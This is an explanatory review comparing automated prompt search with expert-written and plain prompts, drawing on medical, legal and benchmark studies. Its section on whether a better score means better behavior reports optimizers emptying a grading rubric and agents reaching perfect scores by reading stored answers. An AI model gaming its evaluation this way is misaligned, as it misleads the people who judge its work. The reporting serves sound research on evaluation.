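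Researchers usually measure the size of such a search in trial runs, each of which is one attempt at one case. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 trial runs per task, mostly to score candidates rather than to learn from errors. The experiments on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 for all six tasks. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model itself. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per task and averaged 48.9 on Qwen3-8B, six points below GEPA, although it scored higher than GEPA on one of the two math tests.

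### Finding errors in medical notes

Myles and colleagues applied GEPA to a medical safety task, deciding whether a clinical note contains a mistake in diagnosis, cause, treatment or management. Each note in their data set, MEDEC, is either correct or has one wrong sentence that annotators planted. One part consists of scenarios based on medical exam questions, with 2,189 notes for learning from errors, 574 for choosing the prompt and 597 for testing. The other part consists of real hospital notes from the University of Washington, with identifying details removed. The search used no hospital notes, so the 328 in the test set show whether a prompt also works on a different kind of writing.

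The starting prompt was the one published with the data set, which asks the model to act as a skilled doctor and check every sentence. When the model made a mistake on a note with an error, the reflecting model saw the wrong sentence beside its correction. Myles and colleagues searched for prompts for GPT-5 and for six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They tried GPT-5 and the Qwen3 models as the reflecting model, for 28 combinations in all. The table gives accuracy in percent, along with earlier results for two doctors and an older Claude model:

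| | Exam-based notes | Hospital notes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, starting prompt | 72.0 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5, after search | 81.6 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, starting prompt | 60.2 | 53.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, after search | 70.0 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, starting prompt | 67.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Doctor 1 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 71.6 |

This is probably the best result in medicine for search alone. GPT-5 gained more than 11 points overall without any clinician editing the prompt, and it gained most on the hospital notes that the search had never used. Its final score was higher than one doctor's and about the same as the other's.

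The results on the hospital notes also give reason for caution. The two doctors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the starting prompt all did better than GPT-5 did after the search, so choosing a different model could matter as much as searching for a prompt. The two smallest Qwen3 models stayed close to 50%. Myles and colleagues report the variation between repeated runs for the starting prompt but not for the searched prompts, so small differences are hard to interpret. All of these models are also well behind those of late 2026.

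The search changed which mistakes the models made. With the starting prompt, Qwen3-32B flagged 76.2% of the correct exam-based notes as wrong. The searched prompts greatly reduced these false alarms, though sensitivity fell slightly. The best prompt for GPT-5 shows why. It tells the model to be conservative and to accept reasonable variations in practice. It also includes some medical facts, such as the usual cause of one type of heart infection. A physician could read this prompt in a few minutes and object to any line, which Myles and colleagues count as an advantage over retraining a model. But accuracy gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms, while a hospital may consider one worse than the other.

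### Agents that do the optimizing

The claim that search wins by trying far more wordings fits ProTeGi better than its successors. In one of the successful math runs in Giummarra and colleagues' study, GEPA wrote only five new prompts, two of which failed their first small test, but it used 445 trial runs to measure how well prompts worked. Work from 2026 goes further in this direction by handing the job to an AI agent, a language model that can run code and decide its own next step.

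In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent instead of search. They gave the agent a fixed collection of transcripts from another model's attempts at a task and asked it to write a better prompt. The agent wrote programs to count what went wrong, read the transcripts that looked most informative, and wrote a set of rules. In one case it found that 123 of the model's 284 calls to a tool were exact repeats. A loop that reads a few transcripts at a time could easily miss that pattern.

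They tested the method on household tasks in a text-based game, two kinds of customer service, and spreadsheet editing. When both methods had only the same collection of tasks to learn from, the agent's prompts raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate by 16.6 points on average, compared with 10.9 for GEPA. Each prompt cost about $1.60. GEPA was clearly better on spreadsheets, with a success rate of 60.7% against 51.3%. Search methods also won on two of the four tasks when they had extra development data and could run as many new attempts as necessary. GEPA was limited to 120 trial runs in these tests, far fewer than Agrawal and colleagues used, although doubling the limit on one task produced an identical prompt. Each test set had only 40 or 50 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

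The agent's prompts are easier to check than GEPA's because they include figures from the transcripts. The 12 prompts contained 54 of these, such as the number of attempts in which the model had invented a detail to look up a customer, while GEPA's four prompts contained none. A reader who knows how often a problem occurred can judge whether the rule against it is worth keeping.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the search but let an agent run it. The agent chooses which examples to test, when to check a prompt on the development set and when to return to an earlier version. It did better than GEPA on all four prompt-writing tasks with the same number of calls to the model, though three of the differences were under two points. On a set of command-line software tasks, however, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 35.6% to 53.3%, while GEPA reached 42.2%. A run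 cost less than $20.

This method weakens one of the original arguments for search, that every prompt is judged by the same fixed standard. The agent reads the search history and either picks the prompt it judges best, which need not be the one with the highest development score, or writes a new one. In some cases with little data, its choice did better on the test set than the top-scoring prompt. But a hospital that chose search for its fixed standard would have to decide whether to accept a language model's judgment instead.

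### When reflection helps reasoning models

Newer models reason at length before they answer, which might leave less for a better prompt to improve. Giummarra and colleagues tested two such models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. GEPA added 5.6 and 7.6 points on the math problems but nothing on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. This may be because a math problem has a single correct answer, so an error gives the reflecting model something definite to fix. Correct answers to the other questions can vary in wording, and the score penalizes some of that variation.

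They then read every math answer that changed between right and wrong on DeepSeek. GEPA's prompt fixed 18 and broke 4. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally used up its text allowance before giving a final answer. In the other 6, its answer had been mathematically right but in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as "106" instead of "106 degrees". They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty reasoning. Getting the 12 missing answers would matter to a user, but the other 6 fixes only matched the expected format. The study has no equally detailed check for Qwen3.8-27B.

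The same study offers a rough test of whether a gain on the development set is more than luck. If a search compares $k$ prompts on $n$ cases and none is truly better than the starting prompt, the best one will still appear to gain about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference in score between the new prompt and the old one. For DeepSeek on the math problems, $\sigma$ was 0.231, with 100 cases and three prompts, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 3.4 points. The actual gain was 6.0, and most of it carried over to the test set. On the other task, luck could account for 3.8 points and the gain was only 1.3, which disappeared on unseen questions. The formula treats the prompts as independent, which they aren't, so it is only a warning sign.

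### Does a better score mean better behavior?

The case for search depends on the score capturing what people want. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives an example where it didn't. A language model rated software from 1 to 5, and a program rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores based on engineers' judgments. The program replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The model then stopped giving ratings, so the scoring software filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the model's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the empty instructions as the best so far.

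Wrong labels can mislead a search in the same way. In Wahi's work on legal compliance, software mistakenly reversed some human reviewers' decisions when loading them, and the search deleted correct rules from the prompt to match the wrong labels. A person who knew the rules might have questioned those labels. These reports come from one engineer's production systems, with 9 to 100 test cases each, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

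A search can also raise the score by memorizing cases. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA on two successive sets of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and much of it was lessons named after individual tasks. What GEPA learned from the first set hurt its performance on later tasks.

Reading the winning prompt would catch an empty rubric or a list of memorized tasks, but other problems are harder to see. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that the search favored harmless-looking additions that made a model fail. The search produced a prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition math from 76% to 10%. The prompt kept the same task and required answer format, and few readers would have expected the trivia to be more than a small distraction.

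Defenders of search can reasonably reply that the remedy is a better score. Lemos and colleagues used DSPy to select solved examples for a prompt that detects faulty code. Llama 3.1-70B's sensitivity rose from 70.6% to 85.6% when the score was sensitivity, but only to 76.0% when the score was accuracy. A team that cares most about catching faults can write that priority into the score and catch more of them.

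The same approach would work for medical notes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain an error. Prompt A misses 20 errors and raises 90 false alarms, while prompt B misses 40 and raises 45. A search that maximizes accuracy would choose B, which scores 91.5% against 89.0% for A. If a missed error counts as $w$ false alarms, the weighted total is $20w + 90$ for A and $40w + 45$ for B, so A is better whenever $w$ is above 2.25. Most clinicians would probably put $w$ well above that. They can set $w$ before the search begins and still let the program write the whole prompt.

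Some failures need fixed checks as well as a better formula. Wahi's later system rejects an edit that breaks a mechanical rule, even if a model judge approves it. It also includes test cases that no system could pass without cheating, so a perfect score reveals it. Wahi added these after agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, when their true success rate was 68%.

These repairs only partly answer the objection, because someone has to know what to put in the score. Clinicians can say in advance that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, but they are much less likely to think of forbidding an empty rubric before a search produces one. People find problems like that by examining what the search has done, and if they then change the score and rerun the search, the method is no longer search alone.

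## The case for prompts written by people, or left plain

A hospital that doesn't trust its score can skip the search, which is simpler than repairing the score. It can have an expert write the prompt, or leave the prompt plain. The best argument for this is accountability. When a model misses a symptom and a patient is harmed, someone will ask why each line is in the prompt. An expert who wrote every line can give a clinical reason for each. If a line came from a search, the hospital can only say for sure that the whole prompt scored well on the development set.

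People who hold this view add that newer models need less careful prompting, so a search has less to improve, and that many reported gains are noise. Some developers of search methods share the worry about individual lines. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) points out that feedback on a whole prompt makes it hard to trace a failure to one part or to preserve important content in the next rewrite. It proposes dividing the prompt into sections in advance and revising each one separately.

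### Refining a prompt by hand

Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, wanted a model small enough for a laptop to find 16 signs and symptoms in Dutch emergency reports about abdominal pain. For each symptom they wrote a short base prompt, then tried adding up to six kinds of line, such as a role for the model, a list of abbreviations or findings to ignore. They tested each addition on 100 reports and kept the ones that helped. On 236 unseen reports, they compared these refined prompts with minimal ones, which contained only the basic instruction and the annotation rules that two physicians also received. The table gives weighted averages across the symptoms:

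| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompts | 0.810 | 0.929 | 0.910 |
| Refined prompts | 0.859 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| Physician 1 | 0.859 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Physician 2 | 0.793 | 0.980 | 0.951 |

The most useful lines in the prompt drew on knowledge of how Dutch physicians write. In these reports, "N+" means that the patient has nausea and "N−" means that the patient doesn't. A nurse could defend a line explaining this without seeing any test results. Sensitivity for nausea rose from 0.74 to 0.91 when the prompt included that line and a few smaller additions.

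The evidence for other lines is weaker. For the nature of the pain (stabbing, cramping and so on), the only addition was a sentence telling the model that it was a specialist in extracting medical information. With that sentence, accuracy rose from 0.96 to 0.97 on the 100 development reports but fell from 0.95 to 0.94 on the unseen reports. People who try many lines on a small set of reports can mistake noise for improvement, just as an automated search can.

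Even a sensible line in a prompt can make some results worse. The refined prompt for the pattern of pain raised specificity from 0.75 to 0.93 but lowered sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.79. Rewording also hardly helped with some problems. The refined prompt for whether the pain began suddenly or gradually reached an accuracy of only 0.67, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 for the physicians. In the examples that Schipper and colleagues reviewed, the model had inferred an answer that the report didn't give.

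The improvement in average sensitivity is uncertain, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.752 to 0.868 with the original prompts and 0.804 to 0.914 with the refined ones). A paired comparison would be more precise, because both sets of prompts ran on the same reports, but the study doesn't include one. The refined prompts did help with predicting appendicitis. Schipper and colleagues fed the extracted symptoms into a separate prediction model and measured how often it ranked a patient with appendicitis above one without. This figure rose from 0.871 to 0.911, close to the 0.917 and 0.924 reached with the physicians' annotations, though the test covered only 68 patients.

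*Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* (Deiner, Deiner and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gain. The researchers asked GPT-4 how likely it was that a social media post described an outbreak of conjunctivitis, or pink eye, and revised the prompt by hand until it covered many special cases. For example, a closed school should raise the probability, and a post about a dream or a sick animal should get zero. On 1,152 artificial posts with known answers, the correlation between the model's estimates and those answers was 0.71 with the first version of the prompt, 0.75 with the next two and 0.76 with the last. Deiner and colleagues call such gains incremental.

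They also moved the post from the end of the prompt to the beginning, and the correlation fell to 0.63. This arbitrary choice mattered more than all their work on the content, and no one could have known from medical training which order was better. A program could easily have tested both. Neither this study nor the Dutch one compared its handwritten prompt with a searched one, so they show what people can achieve but not whether search would have done better.

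### Six search methods against a plain prompt

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known evidence against search. It compares six search methods with a plain prompt on four tasks. XSum asks for summaries of news articles, WildBench consists of requests from real users, and Feedback-Bench and HelpSteer2 come from research on judging model outputs. Each method tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, and the winning prompt was then tested on 100 unseen questions. The researchers ran every combination of method and task three times, for a total of 72 runs per model.

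The methods were:

- **APE**, the 2022 method of Zhou and colleagues, which generates a batch of prompts and ranks them.
- **OPRO**, in which a language model sees earlier prompts with their scores and proposes new ones.
- **EvoPrompt** and **PromptBreeder**, which combine and alter prompts by evolution.
- **A DSPy-style method**, which selects solved examples.
- **PROSE**, Zhang and colleagues' own evolutionary method, which penalizes prompts that fail badly on some cases.

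The table gives average test scores on Claude Haiku 4.5:

| | Plain prompt | APE | OPRO | EvoPrompt | PromptBreeder | DSPy-style | PROSE | Average change from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.1 | −0.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 69.8 | 74.4 | +4.8 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 69.6 | −0.8 |
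| XSum | 76.0 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 75.9 | −0.2 |

Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the plain prompt, which is statistically no different from the half we would expect by chance if search had no effect. Most of the losses were small, around a point or less, and the largest average loss was 3.8.

The 49% also combines tasks with different results. On HelpSteer2, all six methods beat the plain prompt on average, by between 1.3 and 6.8 points. On the other three tasks, 12 of the 18 averages were below the plain prompt, 5 were above and 1 was equal. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues apply the 49% to those three tasks alone, but the 72 runs include HelpSteer2. If every HelpSteer2 run beat the plain prompt, about 65% of the runs on the other tasks fell short of it. Averaging the scores across all four tasks is misleading in the opposite direction, because it gives a gain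 of 0.9 points from search when the whole gain came from HelpSteer2.

HelpSteer2 was different because it calls for rubric ratings in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku could produce this but wrote ordinary prose by default. The three methods that scored above 74 each found this structure independently. On the other tasks, which accept free text, the model's default output was already close to its best. A person who knew the required format might have achieved much of the gain by asking for it, though the study didn't test this.

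The pattern changed on Amazon's Nova Lite. Only one of the six methods beat the plain prompt on HelpSteer2, but four did on Feedback-Bench, compared with only one on Haiku. Overall, 14 of 24 averages fell below the plain prompt. A team therefore can't assume that a search that helped on one model will help on the next, and Zhang and colleagues propose a quick test to run after each model update.

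### Why small training sets mislead a search

With 20 questions, a program can't reliably tell a better prompt from a lucky one. Suppose 100 prompts are equally good and their scores vary as much from case to case as in the math experiment with DeepSeek. Under the formula that Giummarra and colleagues use to estimate the effect of luck, the best of them would appear to gain about 16 points on 20 questions, but only about 3 points on the 574 notes that Myles and colleagues used to choose a prompt. Real candidate prompts resemble one another, so the actual effect is smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training scores exceeded test scores by up to 5.6 points.

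Zhang and colleagues accept that 20 questions may be too few for some methods, but argue that most teams have no more. They say that if search needs hundreds of labelled examples, that is itself an important negative result. This argument is persuasive in medicine, where specialists have to supply the labels.

Their study has other limits. It used two mid-tier models and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose preferences may differ from those of a physician or teacher. The six methods tested do not include reflection loops such as ProTeGi and GEPA. The published scores also include no prompt that an expert refined by hand, so they support leaving a prompt plain more than having an expert write one.

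In a separate experiment from the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested systems in which one model passes its answer to another. They wrote ten prompts for each model and tested all 100 pairs on 30 questions per task. The choice of prompt for either model explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, while question difficulty explained 19% to 91%. They also found no sign that the best prompt for one model depended on the other's prompt. In simple two-step systems like these, different experts could write and defend the two prompts separately.

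Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, tested reflective search with 30 training examples. The task was a set of hard arithmetic problems for GPT-4o-mini, with 50 test problems and five repeats:

| Prompt | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 62.4% |
| General request to reason step by step | 68.0% |
| Structured prompt for math problems | 70.0% |
| After search with GEPA | 34.0% |
| After search with MAGE, Singh's own method | 46.4% |

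Singh attributes this to overfitting. With so few examples, a cluster of similar errors can push the prompt toward a narrow strategy that fails on other inputs. It therefore makes sense to try strong fixed prompts before starting a search.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Singh wrote a new version of GEPA, ran it for only three rounds and used no separate development set. More worrying, the starting prompt reportedly solved 33.3% of the training problems but 62.4% of the test problems. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty or in how the program scored them. Singh also flags some training scores for checking, because no whole number of correct answers out of 30 could produce them. On a separate set of logic puzzles, GEPA's prompt and the starting prompt both scored 79.2%.

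### Textual gradients

ProTeGi and later methods borrow the language of calculus. In ordinary machine learning, a program improves a model's internal numbers $\theta$ with the update

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where $L$ measures the errors on training examples, the derivative shows how $L$ changes with $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In the textual version, $\theta$ is the prompt, a written critique takes the place of the derivative, and a language model rewrites the prompt instead of subtracting anything.

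If critiques worked like gradients, training on wrong answers would teach the model wrong answers, and long training on a few examples would cause overfitting. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested both predictions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations.

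Neither prediction held. Replacing the correct training answers with wrong ones caused no statistically significant loss on any of the three tasks. The setups with 30 runs each give the clearest evidence, because those with five runs could have detected only very large effects. After 100 steps on the same 30 examples, accuracy on those examples was about the same as after the first ten steps. The model also didn't learn training answers that were consistently wrong.

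Melcer and colleagues think that search mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely learns much from a particular question. On two of the three tasks, asking a language model to improve the prompt without showing it any data raised accuracy. This supports writing prompts by hand, since general advice is easy to write. But search that used feedback on errors usually did better still, so the method can work even though the metaphor is wrong. Labels also still matter, since reversed labels led a search to delete correct rules in Wahi's legal compliance system.

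One successful prompt falsely stated that the liar puzzles were "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", when in some of them the correct answer for one character is "unknown". The error came from a model judge that had wrongly classified a puzzle as fully solvable. The instruction still raised accuracy, because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. A more truthful instruction, to try several approaches before giving up, usually helped less.

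The medical equivalent would be a line telling a model never to diagnose a certain rare disease. The line could raise accuracy on a typical development set, but no physician should agree to it. This is probably the best example of why someone should be able to defend each line of a prompt, since anyone judging by the score alone would keep this one.

Advocates of search can defend using textual feedback without calling it a gradient. *Feedback Descent* (2025) acknowledges that such feedback is "not a literal gradient" and doesn't guarantee that a search will settle on a good answer. The feedback can still suggest what to change. For example, a comment that a drawing of an animal needs a better-defined horn is more useful for the next attempt than a score of 6 out of 10.

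### The reply from advocates of search

The obvious reply to the experiments with 20 and 30 examples is to use more data. Myles and colleagues had more than 2,700 medical notes for their search, and GPT-5's gain of more than 11 points is unlikely to be noise.

More data doesn't always help automated prompt search. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, plain prompts averaged 74.5% across six tasks with GPT-4o-mini. An error-driven search averaged 74.1% with 100 examples, 74.3% with 200 and 74.0% with 300. Putting the same examples directly into the prompt worked somewhat better, averaging 76.9% to 77.8%, and needed no search. The search ran for only three rounds, so a longer one might have made more use of the data.

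Advocates of search also say that critics test it on tasks with little room to improve. *ESPO* (2026) started several methods from a deliberately weak prompt that averaged about 31% across seven data sets. Its own method, which reflects on errors, reached about 75%, and GEPA also produced a usable prompt. Methods without reflection did much worse. The result shows that search can fix a bad prompt, which is valuable to a team that doesn't know its prompt is bad. It gives little evidence about whether search can improve a good prompt, and a competent person might have fixed the weak one just by reading it.

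The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers now train models to do many of the things prompts once had to ask for, such as reasoning step by step and structuring output. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) supports this, reporting no gains from four families of search methods on strong reasoning models. On one task, three of five unconstrained searches produced much worse prompts. But in Giummarra and colleagues' study, search did improve the performance of the two recent reasoning models on competition math.

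*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) is more encouraging for search. It tested six methods on 559 chess puzzles with eight models, and most models improved with at least one method. But the best method varied by model, and the study didn't adjust its significance tests for the number of comparisons. With six independent tests at the 5% level, a model that no method helped would still have about a 26% chance of appearing to improve with at least one.

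There is also some evidence that searches fail for reasons other than chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzed edits from several search methods. Edits that made prompts more complex tended to go with worse results in math and in questions that require several facts, while step-by-step instructions tended to go with better results in logic. These are associations, so the edits may not have caused the differences. If the pattern holds, a search could avoid some failures by favoring edits that suit the task, and a person who knows the task could help choose them.

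## The case for combining them: where expert knowledge enters the search

Picking edits that suit the task is one of several jobs that a hybrid method can give to a person. The argument for such methods has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labelled examples leave out part of what experts know.
2. Automated search finds useful wordings that people miss.
3. Limits on what the program may edit keep the prompt legible.
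4. A search that draws on expert knowledge and stays within such limits should therefore produce prompts that are both better and easier to govern.

### What labels leave out

A label records what an expert decided about one case, but not the reason or what the expert would have decided if one detail had been different. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a plan for a study in which experts help a language model choose software settings, calls this missing part tacit knowledge, which includes unwritten rules, unusual cases and the intuition that comes with experience.

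In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from a large delivery company, where they were building a system to decide appeals over liability for damaged parcels. Some reviewers' comments began with "C:", which meant the reviewer was reassigning liability and therefore approving the appeal. No document explained this convention, and a label that read "approved" would not have explained it either.

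Defenders of search alone can reply that errors reveal such rules. Zha and colleagues found the "C:" convention that way. Over eight rounds, they grouped wrong decisions by cause and corrected the rules for each group. The human-run process took about 70 expert-hours, and a version run by a language model matched its accuracy for $5 to $10 per cycle.

An automated search can learn a rule from errors only if some labelled case depends on that rule. If one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction to a drug, a development set of 200 patients has only an 18% chance of including such a patient. An expert can mention the reaction in the prompt without needing an example.

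Written rules don't always help. Five models averaged 69.2% accuracy with the first set of rules that Zha and colleagues extracted from experts' recorded work, compared with 70.3% without any rules. On 993 other cases, the refined rules raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 43.8% with a minimal prompt to 69.8%, although approving every appeal would have scored 74.6%. The same minimal prompt scored 82.7% on a separate set of 139 cases, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of cases.

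### Wordings that people miss

In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026) compared automated search with more than a year of prompt refinement by experts at their company. Their system answers research questions by splitting the job among several models, each with its own prompt. They ran GEPA from the experts' prompts for this system and from one-line prompts, then tested the results on 50 computer science questions. A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, mostly against criteria that specialists had written for each question.

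| Starting prompts | No search | GEPA | GEPA with instructions tailored to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line each | 0.513 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Refined by experts | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.701 |

Starting from a single line, GEPA did slightly better than experts who had refined their prompts for a year, which supports the claim that search finds wordings people miss. But starting from the experts' prompts gave no advantage, which weakens the argument for combining the two. The comparison used few questions and no significance tests, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 may be due to chance.

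Expert knowledge entered these searches through the scoring criteria, which specialists wrote. GEPA's instructions for rewriting prompts may also have mattered, since the tailored version led to higher scores from both starting prompts. A team with limited expert time might do better to spend it on the criteria than on the starting prompt.

Whether the premise holds also depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about half of the searches ended with a prompt that scored below the plain one.

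### Limits that keep a prompt legible

A program allowed to rewrite the whole prompt can change dozens of lines at once, so a reviewer has to reread everything. A hybrid method can reduce that work by setting the prompt's sections in advance, capping the number of edits per round or putting some passages off limits.

The cost is a smaller search. If $L$ is the set of prompts that the limits allow, $P$ is the set of all prompts, and $S(p)$ is the average score of prompt $p$, then

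$$\max_{p \in L} S(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in P} S(p)$$

This compares the best prompts that exist, which no practical search is guaranteed to find. A narrower search may still find a better prompt within its budget.

*Modular Prompt Optimization* offers some evidence that dividing a prompt into fixed sections can help automated search. Its method, which revises five sections separately, scored 79.1% on science questions with Llama-3 8B. TextGrad, which rewrites the whole prompt, scored 75.6%, and the starting prompt scored 75.0%. On a broad test of knowledge, the section-by-section method scored 61.5%, TextGrad 56.4% and the starting prompt 57.2%. The section-by-section method also did best with Mistral-7B. However, both models are small and old, and TextGrad was a weak baseline because it hardly improved on the starting prompt anywhere. The paper presents fixed sections as easier to interpret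 but does not test this with readers.

A cap on edits gives less protection than it seems to. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that one edit can replace a large block of text and many small edits add up over a long search. Five edits per round for 20 rounds could leave little of the prompt that an expert approved. The paper recommends recording the prompt's total length, the examples added and the cumulative change.

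Fixed sections don't prevent side effects either. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used the same five-section layout and counted the answers that the final prompt fixed or broke, a total they call churn. On 49 questions about hearsay in US law, the final prompt for GPT-4o-mini fixed 8 answers and broke 9, a net loss of one answer but a churn of 17, more than a third of the test. Churn was at least five times the net change in five of the nine combinations of task and model.

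### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all three premises hold, combining them might not be better. Experts can give wrong advice or contradict one another, which may waste the search budget on bad prompts. The two promised benefits can also conflict. In Melcer and colleagues' experiment, a false statement about the liar puzzles raised accuracy. An expert who removed it would have made the prompt easier to defend but would probably have lowered accuracy.

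How well a hybrid method avoids these problems depends partly on when people act, because that determines what they can see and still change.

| When people act | What they do | Parts of control this could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Supply or approve rules, write clauses that the program may not change | Intended behavior, legibility |
| During the search | Choose between prompts, review groups of errors, explain mistakes | Intended behavior, fewer side effects, legibility |
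| After the search | Edit, comment on or approve the prompt, audit its outputs in use | Legibility, reversal, stability on new data |

### Before the search

The simplest design gives the search some knowledge at the start, then runs it without further human input. *PROPEL* (Mayilvaghanan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025) does this for language models with one to eight billion parameters. Its "expert priors" are 50 general principles of prompt writing. No doctors, teachers or other task specialists took part, so the method is barely hybrid.

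PROPEL first finds out which principles suit the small model. GPT-4 rewrites a starting prompt to follow each principle, and the small model is tested with each version on ten examples. PROPEL uses the results to produce advice on which principles to follow and which to avoid. It then runs a reflection loop in which the model that rewrites the prompt also receives this advice.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also tested what happens when the advice is bad. They gave the search randomly chosen principles, no principles at all, or the right principles with "follow" and "avoid" swapped. The table gives the change in the quality of summaries, as rated by GPT-4o and converted to a percentage scale:

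| Advice | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the model | +22.7 | +14.2 |
| Random | +7.6 | +4.9 |
| None | +1.7 | +5.1 |
| Reversed | −6.7 | −7.8 |

Good advice helped a lot, but reversed advice left both models performing worse than before the search. One reason may be that PROPEL normally returns the last prompt it writes, even if an earlier one scored higher. Keeping the starting prompt as a candidate and returning the highest-scoring prompt would give some protection against mistaken expert advice.

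The starting prompt mattered too. The search ended at a rating of about 81 when the starting prompt suited the 1B model, and about 74 when it was deliberately difficult for the model. The search reduced the gap from 27.5 points to 7.5 but didn't close it. This differs from the result of Câmara and colleagues, perhaps because very small models recover less easily from a bad start.

PROPEL could improve the first part of control, which is getting the intended behavior on unseen cases. Its quality ratings measure something close to that. The experiments did not test side effects, stability or legibility.

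Real experts can contribute before a search by judging rules instead of writing them. *Beyond the Prompt* proposed this because people usually find it easier to recognize a good rule than to think of one. In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tried this with nine experts. Their search was for good software settings, such as those of a database, so its lessons for prompts are indirect. A language model proposed rules, and the experts accepted 47 of 61, changed 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5, then answered follow-up questions by email.

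With the approved rules, the search was in the best statistical group on seven of eight tasks, as was EZR, a simple search program that uses no experts and no language model. The median result with expert rules was better than EZR's on seven tasks and equal on the eighth, so the experts may have helped. Two experts reviewed the same proposed rules. One kept eight after rewording two, and the other kept six, but searches with either set reached the same median result.

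This design could improve both the intended behavior and legibility, because someone has read and accepted each rule. Srinivasan and Menzies measured the quality of the final settings, which corresponds to the intended behavior, but did not test whether the experts could predict what a rule would do.

Another of their experiments suggests that giving a model rules isn't enough. Across 49 tasks, a language model that wrote down rules before proposing settings was in the best group on 36, the same as one that wrote none. When it also checked each proposal against the rules and corrected violations, it was in the best group on 44. A prompt search may likewise need a way to enforce approved rules.

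One way to bring expert knowledge into the search is to fix a clause of the prompt. *SkillOpt* (2026), a method for improving an AI agent's written instructions, allows edits only to add text at the end, insert it after a given passage, replace it or delete it. It limits the number of edits per step and protects one section from ordinary edits. A slower process can still rewrite that section, subject to a test on held-out cases. A hospital could go further and let only a named clinician change it.

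Suppose the protected clause is "Always flag a possible stroke." The program can't delete it, but it could add a line elsewhere telling the model to ignore symptoms that began more than a day ago, and the model would then miss strokes. A fixed clause makes a prompt easier to read and restore, but the hospital also needs test cases for the behavior the clause is meant to secure. Zha and colleagues use a check of this kind, which rejects any change to the rules that breaks cases previously handled correctly.

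### Choosing between prompts during the search

People who act during a search can respond to what the program has found. In Li and Klinger (2024), in *iPrOp*, the user chooses between two prompts in each round. For each one, the system shows the text, the model's answers to a few sample cases, the model's explanations of those answers, and an F1 score on part of the labelled data. The chosen prompt is

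$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, P \,\cup\, M(P)} H\big(I(p)\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts from the previous round and $M(P)$ is a set of paraphrases of them. $I(p)$ is the information shown about a prompt, and $H$ is the user's judgment of it. The score is only part of what the user considers, so a user can accept a lower F1 in exchange for a clearer prompt or less harmful mistakes. Other methods ask people to compare outputs instead and use their preferences as the score.

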